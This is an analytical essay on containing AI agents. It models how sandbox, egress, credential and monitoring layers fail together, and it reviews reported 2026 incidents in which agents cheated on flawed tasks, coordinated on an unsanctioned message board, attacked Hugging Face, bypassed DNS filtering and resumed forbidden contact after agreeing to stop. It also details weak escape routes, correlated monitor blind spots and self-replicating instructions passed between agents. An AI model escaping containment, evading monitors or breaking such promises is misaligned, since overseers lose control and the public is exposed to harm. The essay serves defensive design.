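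The five-stage model of Ozer and colleagues shows the same effect. With layered controls and the other inputs at their averages, raising capability from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies each of the first four stage probabilities by 1.55 to 1.74, and the incident probability rises sevenfold, from about 0.07% to 0.51%. With weak controls, the incident probability rises only fivefold, because the stage probabilities are already higher and have less room to grow.

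Ozer and colleagues divided the runs in their simulation of weak controls by the agent's capability and by weakness of monitoring. Where monitoring was weakest, the incident rate rose from 0% in the lowest capability group to 6.2% in the highest. They conclude that monitoring requirements should increase with the agent's capability. The conclusion is sensible, but it follows from the model's equations, as does the ranking of the four configurations.

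### A search for the weakest route

Random faults occur in both the strong and weak parts of a system, but an agent can concentrate on the weak ones. Suppose a sandbox has ten escape routes. Nine have a breach probability of 0.00001 per attempt, and the tenth, which somebody forgot to protect, has a breach probability of 0.01. Attempts spread evenly over the routes would succeed about once in 1,000. An agent that recognises the weakest route and always uses it would succeed once in 100.

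Improving the nine strong routes would make almost no difference in either case. A test that tries routes at random would underestimate the danger by a factor of ten, even if it measured every route correctly. OpenAI's package server was the weak route in the July 2026 incident.

### Many agents that share what they find

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, assumes that no attempt affects another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how far the July incident departed from that assumption. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the main unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

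The agents' attempts also had a shared cause. METR found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible because of a defect in the test. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board. They reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that gave the others information. One agent became a coordinator, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received assignments that could be traced back to it.

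Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that hundreds of agents were using a way to get data out of Hugging Face within hours of one agent finding it. He estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The main participant was a single internal model, so most of the agents were probably copies of it, with much the same skills and inclinations.

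Agents that share what they learn can be far more likely to cause a breach than agents acting independently. Suppose 1,200 agents each make one attempt on the invented system. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one breach is about 1.2%. Now suppose that the agents share everything they learn, and that whatever defeats a layer once will defeat it for every agent. Each layer then has to fail only once. If the agents spend 300 attempts on each layer in turn, they have only a 0.2% chance of failing to defeat egress control, the strongest layer. The chance of a breach is more than 99.7%, although no layer's failure probability per attempt has changed.

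This is an extreme case, because some failures, such as a reviewer looking away at the wrong moment, do not transfer to the next attempt, and more attempts give the developer more chances to notice. If the developer stopped all runs at the first alarm, the agents would have only one chance to get past monitoring, and the breach probability would be about 10%. Sharing is therefore most dangerous when staff treat each alarm as a problem with one run, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

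The actions of the 700 agents count as roughly one event in an estimate of how often breaches happen, as do the intrusions that came from one supplier's mistake. METR's figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their datasets missed a small fraction of the activity, and the investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

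### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Developers increasingly use one language model to monitor another, because people cannot review everything thousands of agents do. If both models were trained on similar data with similar methods, the monitor may overlook what caused the agent to go wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice among the wrong answers. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, and so did more accurate models,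 even if different companies had built them.

This statistic covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not reveal how often a second model errs when the first one has. The measure in Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, builds on one that comes closer:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

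Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this score to distinguish between different wrong answers and to include the models' confidence. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

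They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. The graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One grader from the Qwen family scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a large Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation, and that multiple-choice questions are unlike most real uses.

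Studies from 2026 mostly confirm the pattern with newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with about 0.04 items expected from multiplying their error rates. Some of these shared errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The best single model was wrong on 28% of items. If one correct monitor were enough to stop an agent, adding the other eight would have cut the failure rate from 28% to about 5%, still far above the rate expected from multiplication.

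Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If each model has an error rate of 8%, that correlation means that when one is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time.

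Using a different company's model did not help much. Pairs of leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one (a model anyone can download) reduced the correlation to 0.07. The small models were right only 66% of the time, but by a rough calculation from these averages, a leading model and a small one would both misjudge 3.6% of pairs, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. A much weaker second judge can therefore catch more of the first one's mistakes than another leading model would, but it makes many more mistakes of its own.

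In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), one agent handed work to another in 18,000 test missions. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Some of that may be a cascade, since the second agent works with what the first passes on. But the association between their failures weakened when the second agent used a different model. Changing the vendor as well made no further significant difference. A fact-checking study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), likewise found that an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors than one from the same family.

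None of these experiments had a monitor watch an agent try to leave its environment, so the numbers don't apply directly, but they give a reason to doubt that a monitor's average miss rate holds for such attempts. An agent often makes an attempt because it has wrongly judged an action acceptable, as when Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A similar model reading the same record may accept the same reasoning. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of forbidden actions in tests, but 60% of those that a similar model had judged acceptable. In the invented system, the breach probability would be 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.00006, six times the original estimate.

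### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Restraint, the barrier that the four-layer tree leaves out, may depend on several training methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether such methods would fail under the same conditions.

The comparison covers seven techniques. Three are easy to add to current models: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

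| Condition under which a technique may fail | Techniques affected, out of seven | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |
| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
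| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Models generalize from their safety training in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |

The three easy techniques share five of the seven conditions, so a developer who uses all three has much less redundancy than three independent techniques would provide. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous generalization is the only condition that clearly affects both. No one knows yet whether debate can be made to work in a leading model.

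Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table also contains no probabilities. Two techniques with the same weakness will seldom fail together if the condition that exposes it is rare, or if each technique usually survives that condition.

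The paper covers training methods and excludes monitoring and other controls by design, which is its larger limitation for containment. Its result is a reason not to count several training methods as separate layers. It does not show that a firewall fails under the same conditions as human feedback, though extreme capability could plausibly defeat both.

### Whether an opponent has a failure probability

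Some risk analysts object to assigning fixed probabilities to what an intelligent opponent will do. If an engineer strengthens a valve, the pump next to it still fails as often as before, but an opponent who sees the stronger valve may attack the pump instead. *Intelligent adversary risk analysis* (2010), a paper on bioterrorism, accepts that probabilistic risk analysis has worked for natural and engineering hazards but points out that terrorists can observe a defender's vulnerabilities. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) adds that when an opponent is watching, the probability of an event has to be conditional on the defender's actions.

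Making every estimate conditional on the model, its budget and the configuration, as SandboxEscapeBench's figures are, solves part of the problem. Such estimates are meaningful even for a strategic agent, as long as it tries as hard in the test as it would elsewhere. But they don't predict how the agent will redirect its effort once the developer changes something.

Adversarial risk analysis addresses that problem. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, describe it as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory. According to an overview by Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial risk analysis*, the analyst first writes down her beliefs about the opponent's goals, abilities, expectations and way of reasoning, then solves the opponent's decision problem. Because she is unsure about the inputs, the result is a probability for each action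 the opponent might take. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains that, unlike game theory, the method does not look for an equilibrium among all the players and uses only what the analyst knows.

For example, suppose an agent can try either route A, where it would succeed with probability 0.01, or route B, with probability 0.001. The analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent can tell which route is weaker and a 30% chance that it picks at random. The agent then chooses A with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the breach probability is 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.001 = 0.00865.

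The developer repairs A, reducing its success probability to 0.0001. B is now the weaker route, so the agent chooses it with probability 0.85. The breach probability is 0.000865, a tenfold reduction. An analyst who kept the old choice probabilities would calculate 0.000235 and overstate the reduction as 37-fold.

The hard part is knowing what an AI system is trying to do and what it expects. In July, the agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented that check. An analyst who assumed that the agents understood their situation correctly would have seen no reason for the attack. Adversarial risk analysis can account for mistaken beliefs, but only those the analyst thinks of. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework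 for Cybersecurity* (2019) acknowledges that the method requires more analysis than standard approaches. Ozer and colleagues call the method a natural next step for their model but have not applied it.

Worst-case analysis doesn't require guessing the agent's goals. In the invented system, the probability of a breach is at most 0.02, the failure probability of egress control, however the layers' failures depend on one another. If a stronger model doubles every layer's failure probability, this limit only doubles, to 0.04, while the multiplicative estimate rises sixteenfold. But the limit is too high to support a claim that breaches are rare.

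Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to narrow such limits for chains of agents in which every agent must work. Without any assumption about dependence, the guaranteed reliability of a four-agent chain is zero whenever the agents' average reliability is below 75%. Adding measurements of how often agents succeeded or failed together raised one chain's guaranteed reliability from 25% to 41%. They also prove that fitting a standard dependence model can be worse than having no model, because if the model is wrong, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong answer.

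Even a worst-case limit depends on measured failure rates, and a strategic agent can change those too. If the agent finds a flaw in the egress control that no test covered and uses it on every attempt, that layer's failure probability becomes 1. The limit then rises from 0.02 to isolation's 0.05, the next smallest failure probability.

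## Making layers fail separately

A developer can reduce the number of flaws that would defeat every layer at once, even though it cannot stop a capable agent from searching for them. In the running example, this can lower the breach probability far more than adding another layer. With a common-cause probability, γ, of 0.001, the estimated breach probability is 0.00101. Adding a fifth layer that fails on one attempt in ten lowers it by less than 1% if the shared cause defeats that layer too. Halving γ lowers it to 0.0005 + 0.9995 × 0.00001, or 0.00051, a reduction of almost 50%.

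Halving γ lowers the estimate by about γ/2, while adding the fifth layer lowers it by about 0.9 × Π, where Π is the product of the existing layers' failure probabilities. Halving γ is therefore better when γ is more than about 1.8 × Π, which is 0.000018 in the example. A developer who had already reduced γ to 0.00001 would gain more from the extra layer.

Separating even one layer from the shared cause greatly reduces the breach probability. If monitoring still failed on only one attempt in ten while the cause defeated the other three layers, the breach probability would be 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.00001, or about 0.00011, a ninefold reduction without adding a layer.

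### What separation removes and what it costs

If each run has its own short-lived credentials, an agent cannot use a key it finds in one sandbox to get into another. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends going further and keeping secrets away from the agent altogether. Per-run credentials require a service that issues and withdraws thousands of them. All runs share that service, so agents that steal its signing key, as they did at OpenAI in July, can make credentials for any run.

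Using different software for isolation and egress control prevents one software flaw from defeating both. If the same kernel isolates the sandbox and enforces the network rules, an agent that takes over the kernel gets past both layers. Running the network rules on a separate machine with a different operating system removes that dependence, but the developer then has two systems to patch and needs staff who understand both.

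Separation can also make some rules harder to enforce. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in which four checkpoints cover shell commands, Python code, tools and network traffic. All four use the same policy engine and write to the same history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests once the agent has read customer data, whichever tool it used. Unconnected checkpoints could not apply that rule. However, a bug in the shared engine could weaken all four checkpoints. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the design requires users to trust more code, and that "more code means more opportunity for bugs".

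Monitoring and shutdown should keep working even if the agent has full control of its own machine. This requires a monitor on another machine, logs that the agent cannot rewrite, and a way to cut the network or power from outside. With these in place, the takeover of one machine is no longer a common cause of failure. However, a monitor outside the sandbox usually sees less than one inside it, so a developer may need both. If the system stops runs automatically, false alarms will destroy some legitimate work.

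If one person configures a test and another verifies it against the original requirements, the second can catch the first's mistaken beliefs about what the test requires. This takes more staff time and slows testing. The verifier must also be willing to believe a warning. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, quotes an August 2026 post in which Anthropic admitted that reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about training environments as false positives, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

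A power cut or an overloaded server can switch off several layers at once. Designers can prevent this from opening the containment by making each layer block everything when it fails. If such outages accounted for 40% of γ in the running example, this change would lower γ from 0.001 to 0.0006. However, every outage would also stop legitimate work, which may tempt operators to bypass the layer. Blocking on failure also doesn't help when a layer is running normally but permits the wrong thing. Strands Box denies any action its policy engine checks unless a rule allows it, but the engine never checks access to files that the user has granted directly.

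Physical disconnection removes the most shared causes of failure, because no software flaw or wrong setting can send data over a cable that isn't there. *Guillotine* (2025), by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali, proposes a hypervisor that could contain an AI model even if the model studied the hypervisor for weaknesses. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), which Mickens directs, describes it as disconnected from outside networks, enforced in hardware and fitted with fail-safes like those in nuclear plants.

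Disconnecting an agent from the network limits the useful work it can do. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the company's coding agent has no network access by default, which blocks uploads of private data but also prevents the agent from downloading software it needs. The article also describes how an agent without network access could still alter a program on the user's computer that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox. Similarly, someone who copies an agent's work from a disconnected machine could copy harmful code along with it.

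### Measuring dependence

In normal operation, a breach attempt ends at the layer that blocks it, so nobody learns whether the next layer would have blocked it too. Testers can let the attempt continue in a copy of the system and record what every layer does. They can then compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if the layers failed independently.

Joint failures are rare, so observing them takes many attempts. In the running example, only one attempt in 20 escapes the sandbox, so testing egress control against 150 escapes would take about 3,000 attempts. Only one attempt in 10,000 reaches monitoring, so testing it 30 times would take about 300,000 attempts. If testers disable the earlier layers, they need only 150 attempts for egress control and 30 for monitoring. Because this weakens the containment, they should do it on a network with no physical route out.

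The way testers disable a layer can change the result. If an engineer opens the sandbox by hand, the agent gets out but does not get the administrator's key that a real attacker might have used. The other layers may then hold in the test but fail against an attacker who has the key. A better test gives the agent the key and counts how many layers still work. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, OpenAI has run tests that assumed the inner protections had already failed, to see whether an agent could still reach the internet.

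Analysts can also look for shared causes without running an agent. They combine the layers' fault trees and list the minimal cut sets, starting with those that contain a single fault. Suppose one administrator's key opens all four layers of the invented system and has a 0.0005 probability of leaking. "Key leaked" is then a single-fault cut set that accounts for half of γ. If the developer gives monitoring a different key, that cut set becomes "key leaked and monitoring fails", with a probability of 0.0005 × 0.1, or 0.00005.

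*Quantitative Risk Analysis of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Bao, Shorthill and colleagues, 2021) includes a step that identifies software common-cause failures from duplicate events in a combined fault tree. This step depends on analysts giving the same fault the same name wherever it appears. If two teams called the same proxy flaw "proxy bug" and "gateway error", the analysis would count it as two independent faults.

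### The IEC 61508 checklist

Developers who can neither test for joint failures nor count them might use a checklist. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes one for estimating the beta factor, β. Engineers answer several dozen questions about matters such as physical separation, differences in design, staff training and protection from heat and damp. Each good answer earns points, and the total determines β. In the basic version, β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the computers that process signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

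The checklist makes engineers look for shared causes and lets two of them compare their reasoning. Bao and colleagues also use scoring tables to assign beta factors to component groups in a digital reactor shutdown system, because data on shared software failures is limited.

Adding up points is a serious weakness when scoring security layers, because a containment system could earn points for separate rooms, diverse software and good training even if one administrator's key opened every layer. The total would hide that flaw, and an agent would need only the key to breach them all. The standard's β values also come from engineering judgment and experience with industrial equipment, where failures are not caused by an adversary looking for gaps in the checklist.

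Checklists that score each layer of an AI sandbox separately can miss a weakness that the layers share. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends a scheme from March 2026 that divides a sandbox into seven layers. Evaluators score the strength of each layer from 0 to 4, and a layer earns a 3 if the kernel enforces it and nothing can reverse the restriction. A sandbox could therefore earn a 3 for both its file and network boundaries even though one flaw in the kernel that enforces them could open both. The scores help find a weak layer but do not measure β or γ.

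### OpenAI's repair plan

On 20 July 2026, the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI cut off all outbound network access for workloads in the affected research environment and required them to run in small virtual machines. It later removed the package server from that environment. Under the longer-term plan in its August report, OpenAI would allow some network access again, but aims to ensure that no workload's security depends on a single sandbox, network control or supporting service.

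| Part of the plan | Shared cause it addresses | Dependence that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code | A kernel flaw that opens every container on a machine | Sandboxes on one machine share a hypervisor |
| Separate network controls at the sandbox and across the cluster | An agent that takes over one machine and rewrites its network rules | The same administrator account might control both |
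| Isolating, restricting or replacing shared services | A permitted service that forwards traffic to the internet | Workloads still need some services |
| Round-the-clock alerts and tools for stopping whole classes of evaluation | Staff who treat an alarm as a problem with one run | The same responders handle every alarm |
| Tripwires and automatic checks of the controls | A fault that disables several layers unnoticed | A check finds only the faults it covers |

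OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond, so that ending it would no longer depend on one person being awake. A new protocol will specify who may pause or end a run after an incident. This addresses the confusion of May and June, when different people knew about the message board but nobody stopped the agents.

The automatic checks could be especially valuable against faults that persist. In the earlier example, a fault that defeated every layer appeared once in 500 weeks on average, and weekly inspections kept γ at about 0.001. Daily checks would lower it to about 0.00014, but only if they detected the fault. OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack the research environment regularly. These models might miss a route that a newer model would find, so the results would need updating whenever a more capable model went into the sandbox.

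Other parts of the plan reduce the number of attempts. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If attempts fell by a factor of 100 and the remaining ones were no harder to stop, the expected number of breaches would fall by the same factor, however dependent the layers were.

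### The DNS incident of 20 September

OpenAI published the plan on 26 August. Twenty-five days later, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot by bypassing OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

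Network designers often allow DNS lookups even where they block other traffic, because much software needs them. But a lookup can carry a short message out and a short reply back, so DNS can become an indirect route to the internet, much as the package server did. Contacting the chatbot was a containment breach, although it probably did much less harm than the attack on Hugging Face.

The incident shows that OpenAI had not yet closed every indirect route for this run. We can't conclude from it that the completed plan would fail, because OpenAI was still developing parts of the plan in August and it is unclear which of the new controls covered the run. One breach is also too little data to estimate precisely how often breaches will happen. If they occur at random at a constant rate, a first breach after 25 days is consistent, at the 95% level, with rates from about one every three years to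 one a week.

OpenAI responded better than in June, when staff let the run continue, but the model's restraint looks less reassuring. According to *AI security needs to get much more robust*, a Hindustan Times editorial on the incidents that became public that week, an agent agreed to stop using unauthorised databases when a researcher asked, then resumed contact with the outside. A developer should not count an agent's promise as a separate layer if the agent can break it whenever a task becomes difficult.

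### The case against more layers

Some researchers doubt that adding safeguards is a good response to failures like these. Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about guards at nuclear facilities. He argued that extra guards can make a facility less secure by adding shared points of failure, weakening each guard's sense of responsibility, and encouraging people to take more risks.

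A new layer can weaken containment, just as an extra guard might be working for the thieves. If each guard had a 0.1% chance of being an insider, hiring ten would raise the chance of at least one insider to about 1%, and an insider may be able to defeat the other guards too. A new security tool with administrator access to every machine creates a similar danger. Even ordinary software adds some risk. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a Trail of Bits post reporting that GPT-5.6-Cyber succeeded in tests against an ordinary virtual machine. According to the post, even a harmless-looking feature, such as a display, gives an agent more to attack.

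People take less responsibility when each expects somebody else to catch a mistake. Anthropic and Irregular may have had this problem when neither checked that the test machines were offline.

Sagan's point about risk-taking applies to better safeguards. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access had become routine. It said safeguards and training had made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do had grown. Granting the access may be reasonable, since it is useful. But if failures became 10 times rarer and 20 times as damaging, the expected damage would double. A company that estimated its risk by multiplying the layers' failure probabilities could also believe that failures had become much rarer than they had.

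Defenders of layered security argue for several controls because no single one is perfect. OpenAI argues that when controls are independent, a group of agents has to defeat all of them at once. In its article on Codex, the company adds that training is meant to help prevent harmful actions the sandbox still permits.

Both sides can be right, because each new layer reduces the breach probability by less than the one before. With γ at 0.001, adding egress control to isolation lowers the probability by about 0.049, credential limits lower it by a further 0.0009, monitoring by 0.00009 and a fifth layer by 0.000009. The second layer would do more harm than good only if it introduced a new shared failure on about one attempt in 20, but the fifth would do so with one such failure in about 110,000 attempts. Sagan's objection is therefore weak for the first few layers but strong for later ones that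 share software, credentials or staff with the rest.

### Green on sandboxing

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, examines the limits of isolation in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), where he describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package server in July without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. He also thinks the known incidents may be only a small part of what has happened.

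Green is also concerned about messages between agents. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he compares the July message board to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package cache, and these changed other agents' behavior. Green argues that personal agents that read email, Slack messages and shared documents would provide the same conditions. He notes that OpenAI's researchers have found models will pass on self-replicating instructions, although nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild.

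A stronger virtual machine would not stop a worm of this kind, because the instructions would arrive through a channel the agent is allowed to read. The same instructions could affect many agents without breaking any of their sandboxes, which would make them a shared cause of failure. Whether they spread depends on how many agents read each message and what fraction obey it and pass it on. If 20 agents read each message and 4% pass it on, each affected agent affects 0.8 others on average, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about five in total before it dies out. If 6% pass it on, the average rises to 1.2 and the outbreak can keep growing. A filter that blocked a third of the messages would bring the average back to 0.8, so even an imperfect filter on shared channels could prevent a large outbreak.
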